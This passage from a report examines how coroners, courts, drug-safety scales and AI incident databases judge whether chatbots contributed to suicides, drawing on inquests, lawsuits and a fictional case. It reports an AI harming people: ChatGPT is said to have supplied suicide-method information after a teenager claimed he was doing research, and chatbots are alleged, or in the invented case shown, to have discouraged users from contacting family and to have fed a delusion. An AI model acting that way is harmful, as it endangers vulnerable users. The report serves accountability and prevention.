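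4. A judge who has access to the original decides any dispute about what the reader removed.
5. The custodian deletes the file once the inquest and any lawsuits are over.

No country appears to have set up a custodian for chatbot logs. A custodian would need substantial funding and very good security, since a single break-in could expose the most private thoughts of thousands of people. American companies would also need clear legal permission to send it the logs.

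An easier reform would be to let adult chatbot users name someone who may read their conversations after they die, or refuse their family access. A coroner investigating an unexplained death should still be able to override a refusal, but could withhold the conversations from relatives except where they help explain the death.

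## What it takes to say that a chatbot contributed to a death

Even with a complete log and a careful life history, investigators may disagree about whether a chatbot contributed to a death, because they use different tests of cause. An English coroner can find that something contributed without deciding that the person would otherwise have lived, but a family suing in California usually has to prove this. A drug-safety specialist looking at the same evidence might only call the link "possible".

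### The coroner's test

In England and Wales, a coroner can find that something contributed to a death if its contribution was more than minimal, negligible or trivial. The High Court applied this test in *R (Tainton) v HM Senior Coroner for Preston and West Lancashire* (2016). The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, so the coroner must think such a contribution more likely than not. The size of the contribution is separate from how sure the coroner has to be, so a 90 percent chance that a chatbot was one modest influence among several is enough, while a 30 percent chance that it was the main cause is not.

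Coroners also use the balance of probabilities to decide whether a death was a suicide. For many years they had to be sure, as in a criminal trial, but the Supreme Court confirmed in *R (Maughan) v HM Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire* (2020) that the lower standard is enough.

A chatbot would usually contribute to a suicide indirectly, by affecting the person's state of mind. Coroners are allowed to investigate this kind of link. Doughty Street Chambers cite *Dove* (2023), a case brought by the mother of Jodey Whiting, who died after officials stopped her disability benefits. The Court of Appeal held that a coroner can examine what worsened a person's mental health and then consider whether it caused the death.

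Statistics alone won't establish that a chatbot contributed to a particular death. In *R (Chidlow) v HM Senior Coroner for Blackpool and Fylde* (2019), which concerned a man who died after an ambulance delay, the High Court held that general survival rates alone cannot prove what would have happened to one patient, though a coroner can weigh them with evidence about that patient. A coroner would presumably treat an odds ratio from a study of chatbot users in the same way.

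The test's main weakness is that nobody has defined "minimal". A sleepless month, an argument, a bad school report and a chatbot might all meet the test. An inquest does not decide liability, so the coroner must also avoid wording the conclusion as if it did.

### The civil tests, and suicide as a break in the chain

In most civil cases, the person suing has to prove a but-for cause, meaning a factor without which the death would not have happened when and as it did. They have to show that this is more likely than not, a standard American courts call a preponderance of the evidence.

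California judges ask juries whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's standard instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. This resembles the coroner's test, but the instruction normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, which is the but-for test. Judges leave that sentence out when each of two causes would have been enough alone, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. Influences on a suicide more often add up than act separately, so this exception will seldom help a family.

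Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain between an earlier wrong and the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a collision became mentally ill and died by suicide eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railroad was not liable, because his suicide was not a natural and probable result of its negligence. Later courts have made several exceptions:

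- The defendant meant to cause serious mental distress, and the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A California appeal court accepted this in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960).
- The defendant's negligence caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse. English law is more generous. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held an employer liable for the suicide of a man who had become severely depressed after an injury at work, although he understood what he was doing.
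- The defendant had a duty to protect the person, as a hospital or jail may have when it knows that someone in its care is suicidal.

It is less clear how these exceptions apply when the alleged wrong is the design of a product. But the rule is about who should pay, so an investigator who finds that a chatbot strengthened someone's wish to die should not withdraw the finding just because a court might hold that the person's own decision relieved the company of liability.

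### Scales for adverse drug reactions

Doctors who suspect that a medicine has harmed a patient face a similar problem and use graded scales to judge it. The WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, has four main grades. A reaction is "certain" if the timing fits, nothing else can explain it, it is a recognised effect of the drug, and it eased when the patient stopped taking the drug. Where necessary, it must also have returned when the patient took the drug again. A reaction is "probable" if other explanations are unlikely and the patient improved after stopping. It is "possible" if the timing fits but illness or another drug could also explain it, and "unlikely" if the timing is poor and other explanations are plausible. Two further categories cover cases with too little information.

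Naranjo and colleagues published a scoring method in 1981, with ten questions. An unknown answer gets no points.

| Question, in short | Yes | No | Can an investigator answer it after a suicide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes, though no report on chatbots and suicide seems conclusive |
| Did the reaction come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes, with a dated log |
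| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 | No |
| Did it return when the patient started again? | +2 | −1 | No |
| Could something else have caused it alone? | −1 | +2 | Yes, and the answer is usually yes |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No |
| Did tests find a toxic amount in the body? | +1 | 0 | No, since chatbots have no equivalent |
| Was it worse at higher doses or milder at lower ones? | +1 | 0 | No |
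| Had the patient reacted this way to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No |
| Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes, because the death is certain |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". When the reaction is a death, only four questions can add points, so the highest score is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6. The total is a poor guide to a suicide because a typical chatbot case would get 0 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, or "possible", even if the chatbot had caused the death.

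The scale may work better for changes in a person's condition before the death. If a log and other records show that someone's suicidal thoughts eased during a break from the chatbot and returned when they started using it again, the investigator can answer several of the scale's questions that would otherwise go unanswered. But people may stop using a chatbot because they go on holiday or start treatment, and either could ease suicidal thoughts, so the investigator also needs to know the reason for the break.

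### Five ways a chatbot might contribute

All these tests are easier to apply to a particular reply than to ChatGPT as a whole. A chatbot might contribute to a death in at least five ways, and the evidence for each is different.

A chatbot might contribute to a death by supplying information. A commentary by lawyers and a researcher for the law firm Epstein Becker Green suggests a difference between answering a specific request and trying to incite someone to act. That difference matters less for cause than for blame, since someone can act on information however they got it. Investigators should check whether the person already knew the information, and whether what happened matches what the chatbot supplied. If an earlier web search gave the person the same answer, the case that the chatbot contributed would be weaker. Research on restricting access to means of suicide has found that total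 deaths can fall, so the common reply that a determined person would have found another way is too quick.

A chatbot might also strengthen a wish to die. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents Mathias Habib's family, alleges that ChatGPT led him without prompting into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. KQED reports that he wrote on the back of a painting, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN". "Flourishing" was one of the words his father counted in the chats, so the painting may show that Mathias carried an idea from them into the rest of his life. But The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and he could have got the word from his reading. The date of the painting, along with school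 essays and messages to friends from before the chats, would help investigators work out where he got it.

His lawyers also point out that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. That makes some other explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out, because Sophie Rottenberg's family also knew of no history of mental illness and did not know how much she was hiding.

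A third possibility is that the chatbot fed a delusion. The federal complaint over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death alleges that ChatGPT convinced him his mother was trying to kill him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the complaint as describing a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe". The complaint makes a but-for claim, but with this phrase it also concedes that he was already vulnerable. An investigator would look for the first mention of each belief. If ChatGPT introduced the idea that his mother was dangerous, or made a vague suspicion specific, the case for a contribution would be strong. The case would be weaker if medical notes recorded the same belief before he used ChatGPT, or if ChatGPT's replies questioned that belief.

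Another allegation is that a chatbot discouraged contact with people who could have helped. Daily Journal's *OpenAI sued over chatbot's alleged role in young woman's suicide* describes such a claim in a suit brought on behalf of Kristie Carrier. This is one of the easier claims to check against evidence other than the chat log. Investigators can use phone records to see whether calls to friends fell after the chatbot's replies or had already stopped, and they can ask the friends whether the person tried to tell them anything.

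Finally, a chatbot or its maker might fail to act on a warning. The investigator then has to specify what the company should have done, such as ending the conversation or alerting someone, and estimate whether that would have helped. Records of safety flags are important evidence, but they prove little if the company had no practical way to respond. Whether the company had a duty to act is a separate issue. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The company may also be helped by *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which California's highest court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no legal duty to refer a suicidal man to professional help. A family might answer that a company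 knows much more than a pastor if it monitors conversations for suicide risk.

### Molly Russell

The inquest into Molly Russell's death was about social media, but it is the clearest English example of a coroner tracing a death to what someone saw online. Molly, from Harrow in London, died on November 21, 2017, aged 14. Leigh Day, her family's lawyers, report that she had accessed thousands of posts related to depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest in the months before she died. Her family noticed that she was quieter during her last year, though she seemed brighter in the last couple of months.

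Senior Coroner Andrew Walker heard two weeks of evidence in September 2022. Less than a month before the hearing began, Meta, which owns Instagram, had handed over more than 1,200 posts that Molly had engaged with. Its head of health and wellbeing, Elizabeth Lagone, testified that most of the material was safe but conceded that two posts had broken Instagram's rules. Pinterest's Judson Hoffman admitted that the site had not been safe. Navin Venugopal, the court's independent expert on child mental health, said the material would "certainly affect her" and had made her feel more hopeless.

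Walker did not conclude that Molly died by suicide. "It would not be safe to leave suicide as a conclusion," he said, as quoted in BBC's *Prince William makes online safety plea after Molly Russell verdict*. Instead, he gave a narrative conclusion that Molly had died by harming herself at a time when both depression and what she had seen online were affecting her. (The judiciary's own website nevertheless lists the case under "Suicide", as Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022) shows.)

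He explained that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes produced binges of images, videos and text, some of which Molly had not requested. Some posts romanticised self-harm, and others discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped. He found it likely that this material had harmed Molly's mental health when she was already ill and vulnerable because of her age, and that it "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

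The word "likely" matters because it meets the standard of proof. STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'* also quotes him as saying that the material "may have influenced her in a negative way", which alone would have described only a possibility.

Molly's father, Ian Russell, went further than Walker, the coroner. He said that if the content had been safe, Molly "would probably still be alive", which is a but-for claim. He may well be right, but Walker did not make that finding. Russell also said that the inquest had formally held technology companies responsible for a child's death, which Walker had no power to do.

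Walker sent a report on preventing future deaths to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. According to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022), he recommended that the government consider an independent regulator for online content. A coroner cannot order such changes, but recipients have to respond.

Coroners have since reached similar findings about other products and services. In 2026 an inquest found that gambling disorder and failings in mental health care contributed to the death of Arthur Soames, according to Leigh Day's *Inquest into death of Arthur Soames finds gambling disorder*.

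### Luca Cella Walker

Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old who lived in Yateley, Hampshire, died on May 4, 2025. His inquest took place at Winchester coroner's court on March 31, 2026. The Guardian (2026) reported evidence from Detective Sergeant Garry Knight that Luca had asked ChatGPT about ways of ending his life at about 12:30 a.m., hours before he died. ChatGPT's built-in response was to suggest organisations that could help, but Luca got around this by saying that he was asking for research, and it gave him the information.

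The court also heard about other influences. Luca's former school had a "bully or be bullied" culture, which was identified at the hearing as a formative factor in his difficulties. Particle.news reports that the coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, noted how the earlier death of a student had affected Luca. Police found 14 farewell messages to family and friends. His parents had not known he was struggling.

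Wilkinson concluded that Luca died by suicide. He also expressed concern about AI, saying that ChatGPT seemed to show some worry about why Luca was asking but "it certainly doesn't stop the conversation". He felt unable to act because of the technology's growing scope. Neither account of the hearing reports a finding that ChatGPT contributed to the death. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes an AI-generated summary of the case. *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026) states that the failure to keep harmful information from Luca "directly contributed to his death". That might be true, but it goes well beyond the coroner's reported conclusion.

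In Molly's case, the evidence covered months of exposure, and an expert explained how the material would have affected her. In Luca's case, the reported evidence about ChatGPT covered a single night and came from a police officer. His farewell messages suggest that he had formed an intention to die, and their times would show whether he formed it before or after using ChatGPT. To find that ChatGPT contributed to his death, Wilkinson would have needed evidence beyond the timing that its reply probably changed what Luca did, for instance by giving him information that he lacked and then used.

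ChatGPT may have played a part. A coroner with the full log, a comparison with Luca's earlier searches and an expert witness might have been able to say more.

### The California lawsuits

American courts may have to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to several deaths. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, but Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, which is suing for Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it. The order paused the cases until a single judge could take over. By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal.

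Not all of the 33 cases involve a death. Of the eight that the plaintiffs' lawyers first asked to combine, five concerned people who had died and three concerned people who survived. In their memorandum to the court, the lawyers argue that the cases are nearly identical because they involve the same defendants and the same model, GPT-4o. That is a good reason to question OpenAI's engineers only once, but a much weaker argument about what caused each death. The lawyers describe all five deaths in the same words, as the result of harms such as "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death", although nothing publicly known about Raine's log suggests delusions. The people who died were between 16 and 48 and had different histories. Coordinating the cases does not require a joint trial, so the court can still consider each death separately.

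Some of the claims also require proof of more than negligence. Four of the first eight suits allege that OpenAI broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one of those also alleges manslaughter. If a family could prove that OpenAI acted deliberately, it could more easily overcome the rule that suicide breaks the chain of causation. Proving this would be difficult, because a company can design a chatbot to keep people talking without intending anyone to die.

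Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denies causing the death in the Raine case. OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the court agrees that ChatGPT is a service, the families could lose their strict product liability claims, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Their negligence claims could continue.

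AI companies may also rely on the constitutional protection of speech, or on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from claims over content that other people publish. The Section 230 argument looks weaker for a chatbot, since the chatbot itself produces the replies.

So far, the best-known rulings have not decided causation. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a case. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge treated the app as a product for the purposes of the claim. Murphy's order and the April 2026 ruling on the Soelberg lawsuit were about how cases should proceed. *AI Companies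 Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a legal analysis, predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts.

Expert evidence will therefore matter a great deal. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that the first eight cases would require testimony from at least 15 experts. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a California judge must exclude an expert opinion that is speculative or that the underlying material does not support. A psychologist who merely asserted that a harmful reply caused the death would risk having that opinion excluded, but the risk would be lower if they had compared the reply with dated changes in the person's behaviour.

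The parties will also dispute which other causes the jury hears about. Law360 reported in *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* that in September 2026, social media companies and teenagers suing them disagreed over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Such evidence can distress a family and prejudice a jury, but an expert who ignores violence at home cannot give a reliable opinion about what caused a teenager's despair.

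Some legal claims don't depend on explaining a death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits in which eight state attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A state might be able to prove that without showing what caused any particular suicide.

### One invented case under every test

Nina, who is fictional, was 24 and had had suicidal thoughts on and off since she was 17. In two earlier crises she told her sister, who took her to a doctor, and she recovered. For the last three months of her life she used a chatbot for about four hours a day. She lost her job a month before she died. There is no doubt that she died by suicide.

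Nina's log has 60 messages that mention suicidal thoughts. The chatbot recommended a doctor or a crisis line in reply to 45 of them, but in six replies it discouraged her from telling her family. Nine days before her death she wrote that she was about to ring her sister. The chatbot replied that her sister might not understand, and Nina answered that she would leave it. Phone records show no call, and her sister says they never spoke about it.

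| Test | Likely verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Coroner's test | Contributed | The reply probably helped to keep Nina from her sister |
| But-for cause | Uncertain, and easily not proved | Whether telling her sister would probably have saved her |
| Substantial factor in California | Usually the same as but-for | The jury must also consider whether suicide broke the chain |
| WHO-UMC | Possible | Her history and the lost job offer other explanations |
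| Naranjo, applied to the death | Possible (2 points) | Most of the questions have no answer |

Nina's answer to the chatbot is strong evidence for the coroner because it shows what she decided immediately after reading the reply. Her sister had helped twice before, so losing that support was probably more than trivial. Another coroner might give more weight to the 45 referrals and decline to find that the chatbot contributed to her death, but the evidence would support that finding.

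The but-for test requires a guess about a conversation that never happened. If there was a 70 percent chance that Nina would have told her sister without the chatbot, and a 60 percent chance that telling her would have prevented the death, the chance that Nina would have lived is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. That is below 50 percent, so the family loses. If the figures were 80 and 70 percent, the result would be 0.56, and the family would have proved its case on this point. No expert can estimate these chances closely enough to be confident whether the result is above or below 50 percent.

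The answer also depends on whether the investigator imagines removing the whole chatbot or only its harmful replies. Without the chatbot, Nina would have received neither the six harmful replies nor the 45 referrals. Removing only the six replies makes more sense, because the family's complaint is that a safer design was possible. A company would prefer the first comparison because it gives the company credit for the referrals.

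Even if Nina's family proved that she wouldn't have died without the chatbot, a California court might hold that her suicide broke the chain of causation. If the family sued only for negligence, they might have to prove under the older cases that the chatbot had made her so ill that she couldn't resist the impulse to kill herself.

The Naranjo scale can produce a higher grade if the investigator applies it to the worsening of her suicidal thoughts instead of her death. Suppose these thoughts worsened after her heavy use began, she improved during nine days away with her sister and without her phone, and she declined again when she went back to the chatbot. With dated messages as objective evidence, the score is 2 + 1 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 5, which is "probable". But her sister's company could also explain the improvement, and if the investigator therefore treats the effect of the break as unknown,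 the score falls to 2 again.

### Wording for graded findings

Investigators could avoid some of this confusion by reporting grades in plain words, and by naming the chatbot's conduct each time. No official body appears to have adopted such a scale for chatbot deaths. One possible version is:

- **Probable but-for cause:** "It is more likely than not that this person would not have died when they did if the chatbot had not done the following."
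- **Probable contribution:** "It is more likely than not that the following conduct made a more than minimal contribution. The evidence does not establish whether the person would otherwise have lived."
- **Possible contribution:** "The following conduct may have contributed, but the evidence does not show that it probably did."
- **Contribution unlikely:** "The person used a chatbot, but the evidence makes it unlikely that this contributed to the death."
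- **Not determined:** "The evidence is too incomplete to judge. The following records are missing."

A coroner would normally count only the first two as findings that the chatbot contributed. The fifth should not be treated as clearing the company, especially when the company holds the missing records. With each finding, investigators should also state the main competing explanations and describe anything the chatbot did to protect the person.

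For Nina, an investigator might write: "Nine days before Nina died, the chatbot discouraged her from contacting her sister. This more likely than not contributed more than minimally to Nina's death. She had been suicidal at times for seven years and had recently lost her job. The chatbot also referred her to help 45 times. The evidence does not establish whether she would have lived if she had called her sister."

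## What incident databases and official death records can establish

Careful findings about single deaths would be more useful if researchers could compare them to see whether the same failure recurs. For now, anyone counting deaths linked to chatbots has to rely on incident databases or official death records. The databases cover few deaths and contain mostly families' allegations. Official records cover nearly every death, but many of the forms predate ChatGPT.

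### How two databases describe the same death

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both include Adam Raine's death, and their entries for it show how differently the two work.

People send the AI Incident Database reports, mostly news articles, and an editor attaches each one to an existing incident or creates a new one. A small group of 123 named contributors sent in 84 percent of all submissions. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to include an event only if the harm probably would not have happened in substantially the same way without the AI system. This test resembles the but-for test that courts use, but editors apply it to what the sources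 report and do not investigate whether the reports are true. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge this by recommending words such as "allegedly" and "reportedly", even after a company has settled a lawsuit without admitting anything.

The AI Incident Database has one entry for Adam, with nine reports attached, according to its *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation*. *Incident 1192* (2025) is dated April 11, 2025, the day he died, and an editor's note gives the date of his parents' lawsuit separately. Editors do not always use the date of death. *Incident 1190*, on Sophie Rottenberg, has the date of her mother's essay, six months after she died, so a monthly count based on entry dates would place her death six months late.

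The OECD monitor is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and OpenAI's language models then classify whether the event is an incident. Another OpenAI model writes the title and summary from three of the articles. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later coverage is likely to become a separate event, although the software also tries to group similar events.

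News outlets have covered Adam's death for more than a year, and it now has several database entries. In August 2025, OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) correctly described his parents' claims as allegations, but a machine-written explanation underneath concluded that ChatGPT's use "has directly or indirectly led to injury or harm to a person". OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) does not name the teenager, but it appears to describe the same death and adds OpenAI's denial. By April 2026 this caution was gone, and the explanation in OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) stated that his use of ChatGPT "directly led to severe harm", although no court had yet decided what caused his death.

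The monitor's definitions probably encourage this. They define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and they include no category for an alleged incident. To include a lawsuit over a death, a language model therefore has to assert the causal link at issue in the lawsuit. This may also be why the OECD entry on Luca Walker makes a stronger causal claim than the coroner did.

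The OECD warns that it does not verify the information in its entries, which may contain errors. OECD's *Canadian Mother Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Role in Daughter's Suicide* (2026) places Alice Carrier's death in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, whereas the AI Incident Database describes her as a web developer from Montreal. OpenAI's models also summarise lawsuits against OpenAI, but these entries do not suggest that this has helped the company, since their mistakes about cause are unfavourable to it.

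### What the databases are good for

Incident databases can add an entry within days of the first news report of a death, while official statistics covering that death may take years. If several families describe a similar failure, a company can test for it without waiting for proof that it caused a death. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists other uses for incident reports, including checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurers.

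The databases also preserve a public record. Lawsuits settle, and articles disappear or move behind paywalls. Editors of the AI Incident Database save the full text of each report, so a researcher can still read what a family originally claimed.

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) turned 18 reported cases, three of them about suicide, into 2,160 invented scenarios. They ran these with four language models, and another model judged that about 37 percent of the replies made further harm more likely. The judging model did not see the earlier conversation, so it may have misread some replies. A scenario can reveal a dangerous weakness even if the harm in the original case had another cause. But the paper also describes the 18 as cases in which AI "demonstrably contributed" to severe harm, and citing that phrase could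 make a set of news stories and allegations look like scientific evidence.

Automatic labels can have a similar effect. MIT's *Incident View* uses a language model to add severity ratings and possible causes to reports in the AI Incident Database. Because death is the most severe harm, a fatal case is likely to rank near the top even if the evidence that a chatbot contributed is weak.

Most deaths linked to chatbots probably never reach an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a harm must pass through before it is recorded, and conclude that dramatic cases with vocal, English-speaking victims are the most likely to be included.

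### What the news stories rest on

Since both databases rely on news stories, their reliability depends partly on the journalists' evidence. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* is the most detailed study of that evidence. Its three researchers searched Google News in English and French for specific cases of psychiatric harm linked to generative AI. They screened the first 100 results of each search and found 214 articles, of which 71 met their criteria and covered 36 cases. Although the search went back to November 2022, every article they kept appeared between September 16, 2025, and January 19, 2026.

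Two coders recorded what evidence each article relied on and how it described the chatbot's role. They had this information for 61 articles.

| Main evidence in the article | Articles | "Alleged" | "Contributed to" | "Caused" | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs or screenshots | 34 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Relatives' accounts | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Lawsuit or complaint | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
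| Several sources | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Police or medical documents | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other or unknown | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Journalists were more careful about cause than the researchers had expected. More than half of the 71 articles used "alleged", and only five used "caused". None of those five relied mainly on police or medical documents. Omissions were a bigger problem, as only 4 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation and 38 did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness. Only 18 included details of a crisis line or similar help.

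Chat logs were the main evidence in 55.7 percent of the articles. In this table, that category includes both complete downloads and screenshots that a family's lawyer gives to a reporter. The review has no separate category for articles whose authors had read the whole log.

The percentages are also of articles, not people, although the abstract describes some of them as percentages of cases. Suppose ten people die, and one death gets fifteen articles that quote a chat log, while the other nine get one article each, based on relatives' accounts. Chat logs would be the main evidence in 15 of 24 articles, or 62.5 percent, but for only one of the ten deaths. The 35 articles about suicides likewise do not represent 35 suicides. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 involved a death, but this could reflect repeated coverage of a few teenagers and does not show that chatbots are more dangerous to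 teenagers than to adults.

### Separating harm from exposure

The AI Incident Database had just over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and has nearly doubled since. This growth could mean that AI systems became more harmful, that more people used them, or that journalists reported more of the harm. Given this uncertainty, OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sensibly treats the OECD monitor as a record of media attention. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and health, and follows each theme's share of coverage.

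To measure the harm itself, Mengesha and colleagues estimate how much occurred and compare that with exposure, the number of opportunities for it to occur. They first write a precise question. For self-harm, they took all conversations in which American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025.

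A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries, found 2 for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and estimated how many instances of harm each entry described. The estimates totaled 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three described harm on a large scale. Almost all of the 2025 total came from two of the large-scale entries, neither of which counted deaths. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

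Matches in the OECD monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The nearly tenfold rise in matches was mostly repeated coverage.

The databases could only set a minimum, so Mengesha and colleagues made a separate estimate from published figures on chatbot use. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent of weekly users to all chatbot users in the United States. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the replies were bad.

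| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Those in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The researchers classified the trend as "mitigating" because exposure rose faster than harm, although the estimated number of bad conversations still rose by 1.6 million. To allow for error, they assumed that each harm figure could be as low as half or as high as twice the estimate, and that each exposure figure could be wrong by a factor of 1.5. Repeated random draws from those ranges gave probabilities of 58.6 percent for "mitigating", 9.8 percent for "escalating" (rising harm per conversation) and 31.6 percent for "unclassifiable".

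Even this may be overstated. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad replies, so when they divide harm by exposure, the number of conversations largely cancels out, leaving the improvement that OpenAI reported in its own tests. Those tests used especially difficult conversations, so 60 percent is probably too high for ordinary ones, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same rate. The calculation also counts bad replies, which are very different from deaths. The method is still better than counting news stories, because anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and recalculate.

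### Official death records

The CDC's National Violent Death Reporting System is the most promising source in the United States. State staff combine death certificates with reports from police and from coroners or medical examiners. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* covers all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico for 2023, when about 78,000 Americans died by suicide, homicide or in related circumstances. This summary did not appear until October 2026. At that pace, a summary that includes Adam Raine's death would appear in 2028.

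The National Violent Death Reporting System has more than 600 variables, along with written accounts of each death. CDC's *National Violent Death Reporting System Web Coding Manual* (2021) predates ChatGPT by more than a year, so staff who followed it had no specific place to record ChatGPT use, though they could mention it in the written accounts. *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025) suggests a way to find such mentions. The researchers used a language model to help code the accounts for contact with legal professionals before death, which the system did not record as a variable. They did this about as well as they could by hand. Researchers could code the accounts for chatbot use the same way with little effort.

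Investigators' written accounts of deaths provide plenty of text to search. *Research Domain Criteria and Deaths by Suicide* started with 79,505 suicides from 2020 and 2021, excluded those without an account of at least 20 words, and scored the remaining accounts with automated text methods. But a search can find only what investigators wrote down. Suppose that each year 1,000 of the people who die have recently discussed suicide with a chatbot. If investigators check for this in 10 percent of deaths one year and 30 percent the next, the number of mentions will rise from 100 to 300 even if the danger stays the same. *Mortality Data Quality* raises a similar concern about deaths classified as having undetermined intent, because that classification may partly reflect how well officials documented the death.

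Child death reviews could provide more detail. The National Center for Fatality Review and Prevention reports that all 50 states have programmes in which professionals meet to share their records on a child, discuss the death and recommend ways to prevent others. They enter the results in a national system. The June 2022 version of the form (National Center for Fatality Review and Prevention, 2022) also predates ChatGPT. But the Center's *Pediatric National Fatality Review-Case Reporting System* (2025) shows that the system added questions in 2010–2011 for a registry of sudden infant deaths, and it could add some about chatbots too. A review team may include people who knew the child from school, health care or social services, so it is more likely than a single official to notice conflicting accounts.

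The United Kingdom's equivalent for psychiatric patients is the National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health, at the University of Manchester. When a recent patient dies by suicide, the inquiry asks their clinician to complete a detailed questionnaire. It has asked about suicide-related internet use, which might prompt a clinician to mention a chatbot. But only about a quarter of people who die by suicide in the UK were in contact with mental health services in the previous year, and patients can hide things from clinicians, as Rottenberg did.

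As of December 2026, none of these three sources appears to have published a count of deaths of people who had used a chatbot. Each could start collecting this information without a new institution.

### What companies have to report

Companies could fill some of the gap, but most reporting laws were not written to cover individual suicides. The EU's AI Act comes closest, defining a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including a person's death. A death that resulted from a chatbot's effect on someone's state of mind could plausibly count as indirect.

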